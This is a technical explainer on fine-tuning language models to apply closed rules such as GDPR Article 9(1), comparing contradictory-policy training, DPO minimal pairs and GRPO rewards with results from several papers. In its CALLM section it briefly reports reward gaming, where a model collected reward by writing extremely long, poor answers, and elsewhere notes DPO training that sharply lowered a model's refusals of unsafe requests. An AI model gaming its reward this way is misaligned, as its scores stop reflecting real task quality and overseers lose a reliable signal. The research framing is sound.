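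The team tested the classifier on a separately designed set of categories. Training on public data alone gave an F1 score of 61.1% on the validation set, and adding the generated examples raised it to 84.4%. Recall rose from 46.0% to 95.0%, but precision fell from 90.8% to 75.9%, so the generated examples also made the classifier more likely to predict "yes". Blending the parameters of several versions restored precision and raised F1 to 88.7%. On the final test the blended model scored 91.3%, close to the 94.1% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a much larger model that reasons before it answers.

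The generated examples added new texts and questions as well as pairing them, so the 23-point gain can't be attributed to the pairing alone. The test also kept the question fixed and changed the text, whereas a test of rule sensitivity would do the reverse.

Shieldstral's method should help with some over-inclusion. A model trained this way might learn that a salary is not "health data", even though both seem private. But its questions use words in their usual senses, so they don't teach a model to follow a definition of health that excludes colds. CoPE's smaller variants do teach something like this.

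### Many policies without contradictions

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) relied on a variety of policies. They wrote about 500 rules for business chatbots, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. One rule, for example, limits returns to orders from the last 60 days. For each policy, language models then wrote a conversation in which the chatbot either followed or broke it.

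Training Qwen3-4B on 40,000 of these examples raised its F1 score from 26.7% to 75.9% on a test with rules it had not seen. With reinforcement learning added, the model reached 75.4% when trained on the custom policies and 33.3% when trained on ordinary safety data. This supports the suspicion that a model learns more from many rules than from many cases under a few rules.

But each conversation was written for its own policy, so a model could still learn what a misbehaving chatbot looks like. Independent tests suggest that DynaGuard learned this to some extent. In the deletion test described earlier, DynaGuard-8B did far worse than the untuned Qwen3-4B. *LPG* also reports that DynaGuard's accuracy on another benchmark fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the same rules appeared in a different order.

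The LPG team then altered DynaGuard's benchmark. They shuffled the rules in half the examples and, in 30% of the violations, removed the violated rules and changed the correct verdict to "safe". DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. Qwen3-4B's rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, probably because it tends to answer "safe" anyway. This tendency would also have helped it in the deletion test, so DynaGuard's disadvantage there may look larger than it is.

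The accuracy of the LPG team's own classifier fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%. The team had trained it with a freshly drawn and shuffled list of policies for nearly every example, but no training step replaced a prohibition with a permission on the same subject. This may explain why, in the audit by Sadhu and colleagues, that replacement changed far fewer of the classifier's verdicts than removing the policy did. Varied lists can teach a model to check whether a relevant rule is present, but it probably needs to see the same case under opposite versions of a rule to learn what the rule allows.

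### Where the method breaks

Contradictory training makes the quality of the rules and labels more important. If a policy doesn't settle a case, the person or tool labelling it chooses the answer, and the model learns that labeller's habits. In the Tech Policy Press article *AI is removing bottlenecks to effective content moderation at scale*, a member of the Zentropi team writes that drafting clear prompts is now the bottleneck.

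Hoover and colleagues told GPT-4o to label unclear cases "not violated". In one of their worked examples, the rule is about enterprise customers, but the conversation doesn't reveal what kind of customer the user is. This default keeps the labels consistent, but it also teaches the model a convention that isn't in the policy. A regulator might want the opposite convention, or a request for more facts.

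Another of their examples illustrates careful labelling. A rule requires food safety advice in any conversation about processing fish, and a user asks how to keep farmed fish healthy in hot weather. The correct label is "not violated", because processing begins after the harvest and the rule doesn't cover related subjects such as the care of live fish.

Labelling errors do the most damage when they follow the prior. If a tool wrongly labels 20% of salary records "covered" under the real Article 9(1), a model minimises its loss by giving "covered" a probability of 20% for such records. If the errors are concentrated in records with large debts, the model can learn to label exactly those records "covered". Hoover and colleagues found that people agreed with 92.6% of 743 training labels. That is a good average, but the errors could still be concentrated in the surprising cases.

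For a closed list, a program can often assign the labels. The developer records once that a salary is financial data and a cold is health data, and the program checks which items are on the list. Song and colleagues labelled their images this way. Three models recorded what each picture showed, and all three agreed on 97.5% of about 476,000 facts. The models could still misread a picture, but beliefs about what should be forbidden were less likely to affect the labels.

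They trained two classifiers on images under varying policies, including matched pairs in which one policy allows an image and the other blocks it. Their results also show how well this training carries over to new policies.

| Classifier | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, new policies | Paired score, familiar policies | Paired score, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 86.6% | 61.1% | 79.0 | 50.5 |
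| 7 billion parameters | 86.3% | 69.9% | 73.8 | 70.4 |

The larger model followed policy changes nearly as well with new policies as with familiar ones, although its overall accuracy fell by 16 points. The smaller model's performance fell much more. So a high score on familiar policies is weak evidence of how well a model will handle new ones, at least for small models. The new policies still covered the same seven kinds of risk, so this was an easier test than moving to a new field.

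New rule structures are probably harder still. CoPE's policies all have the same layout, with a definition, inclusions, exclusions and examples. Laws are less uniform, and to decide whether a company may process a leaked diagnosis, a model has to combine the list in Article 9(1) with an exception and the condition attached to that exception. DynaGuard-8B was wrong on 60.7% of the test cases with multi-clause rules and 1.4% of those with industry-specific rules. Complicated rules seem to have been a much bigger problem than unfamiliar subject matter, though each category had only a few dozen cases.

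A training set for law should therefore vary the structure of the rules as well as the items. One version could drop the condition from the exception for public data, and another could add an exception to the exception. Some structures should appear only in the test.

### From online posts to statutes

None of these teams tested its model on a statute, and nobody else appears to have published a test of whether training on contradictory moderation policies helps a model apply closed legal rules. Hoover and colleagues used the GDPR and HIPAA as topics for some of their rules, but those rules cover what a chatbot may do in a conversation, not whether a case falls under a provision of either law.

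Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to other kinds of rule. Hoover and colleagues had DynaGuard check another model's answers on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and explain any violations so that the model could try again. The model's score rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from three other safety classifiers made no difference or slightly lowered the score. Comparing a salary with a list of data types also resembles comparing a post with a list of protected groups, so at least some of the skill probably carries over.

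Statutes add difficulties that moderation policies don't have, though. No model has memorised a policy that Zentropi has just written, so CoPE's training has to overcome only general attitudes towards offensive posts. A model given an amended Article 9(1) also has to set aside the exact text of the real article and years of commentary on it. And while moderation policies come with definitions and borderline examples, a statute may define its terms several articles away or leave them to the courts.

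Training on altered statutes counters the model's reliance on memorised text, but it could confuse the model about the real law. A model that has seen thousands of altered GDPR articles that omit health might give a wrong answer about what the GDPR protects. Labelling the altered versions as company rules and mixing in questions about the real GDPR should reduce this risk. The CoPE results can't show whether this works, because CoPE's invented policies have no official versions that a model could confuse them with.

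A direct test would need three copies of the same small model. One copy trains on moderation posts under contradictory policies, another on the same posts under a single policy for each subject, and the third gets no further training. All three then take the near-miss test for Article 9(1). If the first copy gets clearly more groups entirely right than the second, it has learned something from the contradictions that carries over to law.

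## Preference pairs that differ only in the rule's details

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on a correct answer without indicating which part of it matters. In a 60-word explanation of why Article 9(1) does not cover a salary, perhaps five words give the deciding reason, but the training loss counts all 60. Preference optimisation adds a wrong answer for comparison. If the wrong answer differs from the correct one in a single detail, the comparison isolates that detail. Two training items form a *minimal pair* if they differ only in the detail that decides which is correct.

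Each preference pair contains two different answers for the same article and record, whereas the training sets in the previous section kept the record fixed and changed the article.

### The DPO objective

Developers often train on pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × M)

M = ln [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − ln [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

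- x is the prompt, here Article 9(1), the record and the question.
- y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability from the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.
- M is the margin, which measures how much more training has raised the chosen answer than the rejected one.
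- β is a positive constant. With a small β, the model can move further from the reference model before the loss levels off.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so M is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training raises M to 10, then β × M is 1, σ(1) is about 0.731 and the loss is 0.313.

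*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula from a different goal, which is to maximise a reward r(x, y) minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the reference model. The best model for that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives β × ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels that term and leaves β × M. So σ(β × M) is the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer, and no separate reward model is needed.

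A margin M of 10 means the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has grown by a factor of about 22,000. Answers that differ in dozens of words can reach that through many small changes, but answers that differ in one word can't. DPO still keeps pushing their probabilities apart, with a strength proportional to σ(−β × M), which starts at 0.5. If a model began with even odds between the right and wrong word and now favours the right one by 99 to 1, the margin is only 4.6 and σ(−β × M) is still 0.39. The extra pushing has side effects that matter later.

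### A pair for the salary record

For the record of a salary and credit card debt, a developer could write this pair:

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chosen | The article lists origin, opinions, beliefs, union membership, genetic data, biometric data for identification, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Salary and debt match none of these, so the verdict is "not covered". |
| Rejected | The article lists origin, opinions, beliefs, union membership, genetic data, biometric data for identification, health, finances, sex life and sexual orientation. Salary and debt match one of these, so the verdict is "covered". |

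The rejected answer's only mistake is the invented item, and the rest of the answer follows from it. If the developer changed the list but left the verdict at "not covered", the rejected answer would contradict itself, and a model could recognise it as worse without reading the article.

One pair of this kind doesn't teach a model to read the article, though. It can get the same low loss by learning to prefer "not covered" for salaries. The remedy is a second pair with finances added to the article and the two answers exchanged, so that "covered" becomes the chosen verdict. If training shifts the model's preference by the same amount whichever article is in the prompt, the margin is M for one pair and −M for the other. Their average loss is then:

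½ × [ln(1 + e^(−β × M)) + ln(1 + e^(β × M))]

If the model ignores the article, its average loss on the two pairs is never below 0.693, the value before training. When β × M is 1, for example, the two losses are 0.313 and 1.313, and the average is 0.813. The model can lower the average below 0.693 only by responding to the article, as with the contradictory policies in the previous section.

Xu and colleagues built a related comparison into the distillation method described earlier. Each training question came with two documents that supported different answers. They added a penalty to the ordinary distillation loss whenever a document's own answer did not outscore the other document's answer by a set margin. After this training, Qwen3-4B answered 42.7% of questions about edited papers correctly, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost through ordinary distillation.

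In the comparison of variants, training on the paired documents without any answer-level term scored 4.2 points lower than the full method, about the same as ordinary distillation. A term that only rewarded the correct answer closed part of that gap, and comparing the two answers added another 1.8 points. A model can therefore train on both versions of a document without learning much from the difference between them.

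### Preferring the document to memory

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make models follow documents that contradict well-known facts. Their dataset, ConFiQA, has three parts with 6,000 questions each. They took facts about the subjects of heavily visited Wikipedia pages, had GPT-4 write a short description around each fact, and replaced the key name.

In one example, the altered text describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as the leader of the United States. The question is who is head of state of the country where Moore is a citizen. The reasoning in the chosen answer follows the altered text to Komšić, while the reasoning in the rejected answer follows the real facts to Charles III.

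The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer on the simplest part of ConFiQA, which has one altered fact per question. Answers that also mentioned the real fact or disputed the altered one didn't count. In the "Bob" column, the prompt presents the document as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

| Model | Untuned | "Bob" prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
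|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

DPO produced large gains, and some of them carried over to other datasets. On a version of Natural Questions with altered passages, the four models' scores rose from 51–61% to 89–98%. The hardest part of ConFiQA, where every step in a chain of facts is false, remained difficult, though Qwen2-7B's score there rose from 10.0% to 54.9%.

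The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less convincing. Bi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same faithful answers, and the models' scores changed by less than 2 points. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples normally changes a model's behaviour more than that, even if not in the intended way, so the baseline may have been undertrained. For three of the four models, the "Bob" prompt improved scores much more without any training.

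The training didn't seem to damage what the models knew. On TruthfulQA, which tests factual answers without a supplied document, scores changed by about 2 points at most. A model trained to follow closed rules should still be able to explain that financial data is sensitive when someone asks about privacy in general, and set that view aside when someone asks what Article 9(1) lists.

In every pair in this data, the rejected answer is the one the model remembers. With a question about a head of state, the model still has to read the document to find the replacement, because many other names are possible. But a verdict has only two values, so if a developer copied this design for legal verdicts, a model could learn to give the opposite of its prior without reading the article. The set therefore also needs pairs where the prior and the article agree, such as a cancer diagnosis under the real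 article.

The altered passages are also rough. One describes a film as "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai" because a program replaced "India" and its variants. It isn't unreasonable for a model to discount such a passage. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, newer models followed a short false document almost every time when told to use only that document, so the headline gains probably overstate what this training would add to a current model on simple questions.

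### One wrong detail in a regulation

In *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) applied minimal pairs to regulatory text, a method they call DetailDPO. A model receives 1 to 15 documents and a question, such as whether a hydrogen storage facility complies. It returns a verdict, the applicable requirements and a quotation for each.

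Liu and colleagues sort the errors into five types. A program creates each rejected answer by introducing exactly one error into a correct answer.

| Type | Correct detail | Wrong detail | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At most 70.0 megapascals | At most 75.0 megapascals | Changes the number by 10% to 20% |
| Unit | 70.0 megapascals | 70.0 bar | Changes the unit and keeps the number |
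| Scope | Stationary storage | All storage systems | Broadens or narrows the phrase |
| Level | Operators "shall" hold a certificate | Operators "should" hold a certificate | Replaces the word of obligation |
| Condition | Required above 50 megapascals | Always required | Changes or drops the condition |

Adding an item to the list in Article 9(1) would be a scope error. Ignoring the requirement that biometric data be processed for the purpose of identifying someone would be a condition error, and so would dropping "by the data subject" from the exception for public data.

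The benchmark, DetailBench, draws on 172 regulatory documents from China, the United States and the European Union, plus 150 synthetic ones. Its 13,000 pairs are split into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Each error type makes up a fifth of the training pairs, and no test document appears in training.

The main measure is the *Detail Error Rate* (DER):

DER = number of details the model gets wrong / total number of details

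If the correct answers contain 200 details and the model gets 22 wrong, the DER is 0.11. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with two larger commercial models for comparison:

| Model and training | DER | Compliance verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 0.28 | 65% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.19 | 73% |
| Generic DPO | 0.15 | 77% |
| DetailDPO | 0.11 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 0.16 | 78% |
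| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untuned | 0.18 | 76% |

Generic DPO used the same documents and correct answers as DetailDPO, but its wrong answers were randomly generated. The gap between its 0.15 and DetailDPO's 0.11 is therefore the best evidence that minimal pairs help beyond DPO itself, and it is much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.01. A small part of the gap may come from an extra term in DetailDPO's loss that rewards accurate quotations, which the generic version may not have had. Without that term, DetailDPO still reached 0.12.

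Larger models started with fewer errors and also improved. DER fell from 0.22 to 0.08 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Long inputs remained harder than short ones. DetailDPO cut the 7-billion-parameter model's DER from 0.36 to 0.15 on inputs of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and from 0.22 to 0.08 on the shortest inputs.

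### Scope errors and added items

Scope is the error type closest to over-inclusion.

| DER by type, Qwen2.5-7B | Untuned | Supervised fine-tuning | Generic DPO | DetailDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Unit | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Scope | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Level | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Condition | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The untuned model got about one scope in four wrong, and the trained one about one in twelve. Half of the improvement came with ordinary fine-tuning, a quarter with generic DPO, and a quarter with the minimal pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that minimal pairs help less with scopes and conditions because these run over several words, which spreads out the training signal. The figures fit this explanation only loosely, since units are short and also improved by only 4 points over generic DPO, the same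 as scopes.

A scope DER of 0.08 combines scopes that the model broadened with scopes that it narrowed, so it doesn't mean an over-inclusion rate of 8%. A model that never added anything could still score 0.08 by leaving things out.

The scoring could also miss the error that matters for closed lists, which is an added item. For scopes, a program compares the words in the model's phrase with those in the correct phrase and accepts the answer if their F1 score is at least 0.8. People check scores between 0.7 and 0.9. This catches "all storage systems" in place of "stationary storage", since the phrases share only one word. But if the correct scope is a 40-word list and the model copies it with three extra words, "data concerning finances", precision is 40/43, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.96. The program would accept that answer without human review, so a test for closed lists has to compare items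 rather than words.

Most of the errors in DetailBench probably aren't caused by a domain prior, either. In the paper's main example, a facility operates at 75 megapascals and the standard sets a limit of 70. The untuned model made a reading error in a long prompt, copying the 75 from the question and reporting it as the limit. Such an error affects the user the same way as one caused by the prior, but fixing it doesn't show that the method can overcome a belief such as "financial data is sensitive".

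Some skill at copying details accurately carried over to new subjects. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on the regulatory material, then tested it on company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and on clinical guidelines. For the filings, DER was 0.26 for the untuned model, 0.21 after fine-tuning, 0.18 after generic DPO and 0.15 after DetailDPO. For the guidelines, the corresponding figures were 0.24, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.14. The rule stayed the same throughout these tests, so they don't measure rule sensitivity.

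### Does training concentrate on the detail?

Liu and colleagues explain their results with a theorem about gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the direction and size of a training adjustment. DPO's gradient for a pair is proportional to a sum over the positions in the two answers. Each position contributes the gradient for the chosen answer's token minus the gradient for the rejected answer's token.

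The answers and their contexts are identical before the changed detail, so the contributions there are zero. The theorem assumes that each contribution has a length of at least δ at the changed tokens and at most ε at the shared tokens after the change. If there are m of these shared tokens, the sum of their contributions has a length of at most m × ε, by the triangle inequality.

The next step in the theorem uses the triangle inequality again to conclude that n changed tokens contribute at least √n × δ. This doesn't follow, because the triangle inequality gives an upper bound on the length of a sum, and the step needs a lower bound. Two contributions of length δ that point in opposite directions add up to zero. The √n × δ bound would hold if the contributions were at right angles to each other, and a larger bound of n × δ would hold if they all pointed the same way, but neither is guaranteed.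 The argument works when a single token changes, as when "should" replaces "shall", because nothing can cancel. It can fail for a scope phrase of several words, which is the case that matters most here.

Even with the bound repaired, the theorem's condition is hard to meet. In an answer of 100 tokens with 4 changed, the signal concentrates on the detail if 96 × ε is less than 2 × δ, so a changed token would have to contribute more than 48 times as much as a shared one. Liu and colleagues measured an average ratio of 3.8 between changed and shared tokens for DetailDPO, and 1.1 for generic DPO.

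Changed tokens typically make up 1% to 5% of the text, according to the paper. At 5%, a ratio of 3.8 gives them about 17% of the summed lengths, compared with 6% at a ratio of 1.1. Minimal pairs shift the signal towards the detail, but most of it still comes from the shared tokens, unless their contributions largely cancel. The main evidence for DetailDPO is therefore the measured drop in errors, which doesn't depend on the proof.

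### When the correct answer becomes less likely

Yuan and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues, in the 2024 *Smaug* paper, found that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer when the answers in each pair are nearly identical. This can happen because the loss depends only on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's.

| Change in ln π, chosen answer | Change in ln π, rejected answer | Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 |
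|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −6 | 10 | 0.313 |
| −5 | −15 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the second row, the correct answer has become about 150 times less likely, and DPO treats the result as equally good.

Yuan and colleagues explain the fall. Suppose both answers continue with the same word after the changed detail, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9 after the correct detail and 0.8 after the wrong one. DPO pushes the first probability up and the second down. The push on a word's raw score is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. Because the two contexts are nearly the same, both pushes act on almost the same score, and the net push of −0.1 makes the word less likely in both answers.

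In their simplified model, training leaves the chosen answer's token probabilities unchanged before the detail, raises them at the detail and lowers them at every shared token afterwards, so the total fall grows with the length of the shared ending. They confirmed this by training GPT-2 small, a very old model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were only "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. It became less likely when both answers continued with "sentiment", and even less likely when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

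This result is awkward for the salary pair above, where the invented item is in the middle of a list and a long, mostly shared ending follows. A developer could shorten the ending or put the deciding words last. DetailDPO's theorem also assumes that the shared tokens after the change are unimportant. Each may contribute little, but a long answer has many of them, so their combined effect could matter.

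DetailDPO's error rates still fell. The probability lost by the chosen answers may have gone to paraphrases with the same correct details, or the method may have prevented this loss. Its extra term for quotations should help prevent it by raising the probability of part of the correct answer. Liu and colleagues report error rates but not the probabilities of the chosen answers, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

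### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. The fall is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, but in the paper's experiments the probability often moved to answers that meant the opposite. For example, training small models to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

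The same thing happened on a more realistic task, when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests using pairs of answers the model itself had written. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and one was just the better refusal. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The same problem could arise with closed rules if a developer wants to teach a model to give the right reason as well as the right verdict. The chosen answer might be "not covered, because no listed item matches" and the rejected one "not covered, because an employer needs salary data to pay its staff". Both give the same verdict, as the two refusals did, so training the model against the second could make it less likely to give that verdict at all. This may not happen, but it would be sensible to start with pairs whose verdicts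 differ, and to check the model's verdicts after training on pairs that differ only in their reasons.

Razin and colleagues disagree with Pal and colleagues about the cause. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences, sorted by how similar the two answers were. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict which groups would suffer displacement. A measure based on the model's *hidden embeddings*, the lists of numbers it computes at each position before predicting the next token, predicted it well:

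score = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is their inner product, which is large when the sums point the same way, and the second is the squared length of H⁺. The chosen answer's probability tends to fall more when the score is higher.

This doesn't rule out a problem with minimal pairs. UltraFeedback consists of free-form answers, and probably few of its pairs differ in only one word, so even the group with the smallest edit distances is weak evidence about pairs as close as DetailDPO's. The fall occurred in the GPT-2 experiment, which did use such pairs. Razin and colleagues also noticed that in high-scoring pairs the rejected answer was often longer. A wrong answer that adds an item to a list is slightly longer than the correct one, and this would balance out if each pair were also used with an amended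 article that makes the rejected answer correct.

### Proposed fixes

Pal and colleagues' own fix, called DPOP, penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability. In Yuan and colleagues' notation, it changes the loss to:

loss = −ln σ(β × M − λ × max(0, ln π_ref(y⁺ | x) − ln π(y⁺ | x)))

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.5, a value invented for illustration, the loss in the first row of the last table stays at 0.313 because the chosen answer has become more likely. In the second row, the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 5, so the expression inside σ is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and the loss rises to 1.70, which discourages that outcome during training. When Yuan and colleagues compared methods on a summarisation dataset, DPOP and three others that directly support the chosen answer consistently raised its probability, whereas plain DPO made both answers less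 likely.

Razin and colleagues tried a similar remedy, adding a fine-tuning term for the chosen answer to the loss, and it prevented the drop in refusals. The refusal rate rose more when they instead kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores on a length-adjusted version of their measure. This filtering favours pairs whose answers differ clearly, so a developer who builds minimal pairs on purpose can't easily use it. Adding the fine-tuning term is more practical in that case.

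The problem persists despite these fixes. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average probability of chosen answers in a test set fell after DPO, and proposed another change to the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same fall in a small model, Pythia-410M, with probability shifting to outputs in which the model was already confident. This shift would be especially harmful for closed rules, because a confident output about a salary record may well come from the domain prior. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026), a theoretical analysis, still notes that both answers can lose probability while their ratio improves.

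As a simple precaution, developers can record the probability the model gives the chosen answers on held-out pairs. If that probability falls while the margin between chosen and rejected answers grows, they should check what the model now writes instead.

### Where the wrong answers come from

The quality of the pairs limits what any of these methods can teach, and DetailBench is less natural than its description suggests. Of its 172 "real" documents, 65 are Chinese standards on hydrogen. Liu and colleagues couldn't get the full text of some of these, so they reconstructed them from public metadata and clause structures. A model can follow a reconstructed standard as literally as an official one, but reconstructed clauses are probably tidier than real ones, with fewer cross-references and exceptions. The long inputs are also padded. In the main example, regulatory text makes up about 2,000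 of roughly 25,000 tokens.

The machine-made errors are a bigger concern because they can miss the mistakes the model actually makes. From a limit of 70 megapascals, the program produces wrong limits of 56 to 63 or 77 to 84, and neither range includes 75, the untuned model's actual mistake. Scope errors have the same weakness. A program that broadens phrases at random might add shoe sizes to Article 9(1), but a model learns little from avoiding a mistake it would never make. A rejected answer that adds finances is useful because the model is inclined to add them.

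Some machine-made rejected answers can also be identified without the rule, because they contradict themselves. DetailDPO changes one detail and leaves every other token as it was. If an answer says that a facility at 75 megapascals breaks a limit of 70, and the program raises the limit to 80, the rejected answer still reports a violation. Its quotation may also still give the old limit. A model could learn to reject contradictions, which is useful, without learning to check answers against the rule.

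In *CLAIR*, the method from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the model in training writes an answer, and another model, usually a stronger one, revises it as lightly as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision becomes the chosen one. The two answers were more alike than in pairs made by picking the better of two independent answers. *DCRM* (2025) rates such pairs by comparing how much better the chosen answer is with how much the two answers differ, so a pair scores well when most of the difference is intended.

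For Article 9(1), a developer could run the untuned model on near misses such as salaries, debts and bank passwords, and keep the answers that wrongly say "covered". A stronger model would then remove the invented item or irrelevant reason from each answer and correct whatever depends on it. A program should check each corrected verdict against the list, in case the stronger model has the same prior. The developer would do the same with listed items that the untuned model leaves out, such as the note about a cold, and repeat the process under amended versions of the article. Otherwise, the chosen verdict would nearly always be "not covered".

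## Reinforcement learning with rewards drawn from the rule

To build a preference pair, a developer has to find or write two answers. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's own answers. What the model learns about Article 9(1) depends on what this score, called the *reward*, measures.

The simplest reward checks the verdict. A program compares "covered" or "not covered" with the correct label and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This takes little compute, but it also rewards a correct verdict justified by the wrong reason, such as an employer's need to pay its staff.

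A developer can tie the reward more closely to the list by scoring each item. The model would label each of the eight kinds of data in Article 9(1) as matching the record or not, and the reward would be the share of correct labels. Partial credit is risky because a model that wrongly matches the salary to health data but gets the other seven items right still receives 7/8 of the reward, although its verdict is wrong. It is safer to give the reward only when all eight labels are correct.

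The third option is a *judge*, a second language model that reads the explanation and scores how well it follows the rule. A judge can mark down the answer about paying staff, but it has its own domain prior.

### One training step

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the algorithm behind the two compliance systems described next. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average:

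advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers about the salary record, and the reward for each is its verdict score plus a judge's score between 0 and 1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Answer | Verdict score | Judge's score | Reward | Advantage, verdict only | Advantage, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No listed item matches, so not covered | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.00 | +1.44 |
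| An employer needs salary data to pay staff, so not covered | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1.00 | +0.43 |
| Debt describes financial health, so covered as health data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.00 | −0.86 |
| Financial data is sensitive, so covered | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.01 |

Training then raises the probability of the answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. For each token, it tries to increase this quantity:

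min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

- A is the advantage of the whole answer, so every token in an answer gets the same one.
- ρ is the token's probability in the model being trained, divided by its probability in the version that wrote the answer.
- The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good answer gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%.
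- KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

With the judge included, the answer about paying staff still has a positive advantage, because its correct verdict outweighs its poor reason. Multiplying the two scores would fix this. The rewards would be 0.9, 0.2, 0 and 0, and that answer's advantage would fall to −0.20.

GRPO also needs the answers in a group to receive different scores. If all four verdicts are wrong, a verdict reward gives every answer the same score, and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that wrongly answers "covered" 62% of the time, as in the earlier invented example, produces four wrong verdicts in about 15% of groups. At 88% this happens in 60% of groups, and at 98% in 92%. So the model learns least from a verdict reward when its domain prior is strongest. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand can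 help by making the correct answer common enough to reinforce.

### CALLM and its judge

Australia's Modern Slavery Act requires companies to report on the risk of forced labour in their operations and supply chains. In *Judging by the Rules*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025) trained a model called CALLM to check these reports. It reads one sentence at a time, with some context, and decides whether the sentence meets a particular reporting criterion.

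The model works from *key rules* rather than the Act itself. Experts condensed the requirements for each of nine criteria into these rules, and the researchers say a language model could also draft them for people to review. Some are close to closed rules. Under the approval criterion, for example, only a company's principal governing body can approve the report, and "considered by the board" isn't enough. Others are open, such as the risk criterion, which describes what relevant sentences "may include".

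Condensing a law into key rules can change its meaning. According to the paper's introduction, approval by a chief executive also counts, but the key rules exclude delegation to individuals. A model trained on the key rules will follow them whether or not they match the law.

The judge, CA-Judge, is JudgeLRM-7B, a small model built for grading. It receives the key rules, CALLM's explanation and the verdict, and returns a score from 0 to 1 based on six qualities:

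- accuracy in applying the rules
- clarity
- coverage of every relevant key rule
- consistency between the explanation and the verdict
- use of the rules' wording as evidence, with no invented rules
- signs of self-checking

CALLM's reward adds this score to three others, for the correct verdict, the required format and the required tags, all with equal weight. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 2,000 steps without the judge, then for 5,000 more with it. When they set the drift penalty β to 0.001 in early runs, the model collected reward by writing extremely long, poor answers. Raising β to 0.04 largely stopped this.

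| Model | Average F1, Australia | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALLM | 0.639 | 0.620 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | 0.617 | 0.573 | 0.614 |
| Same small model, trained without the judge | 0.559 | 0.560 | 0.589 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.550 |

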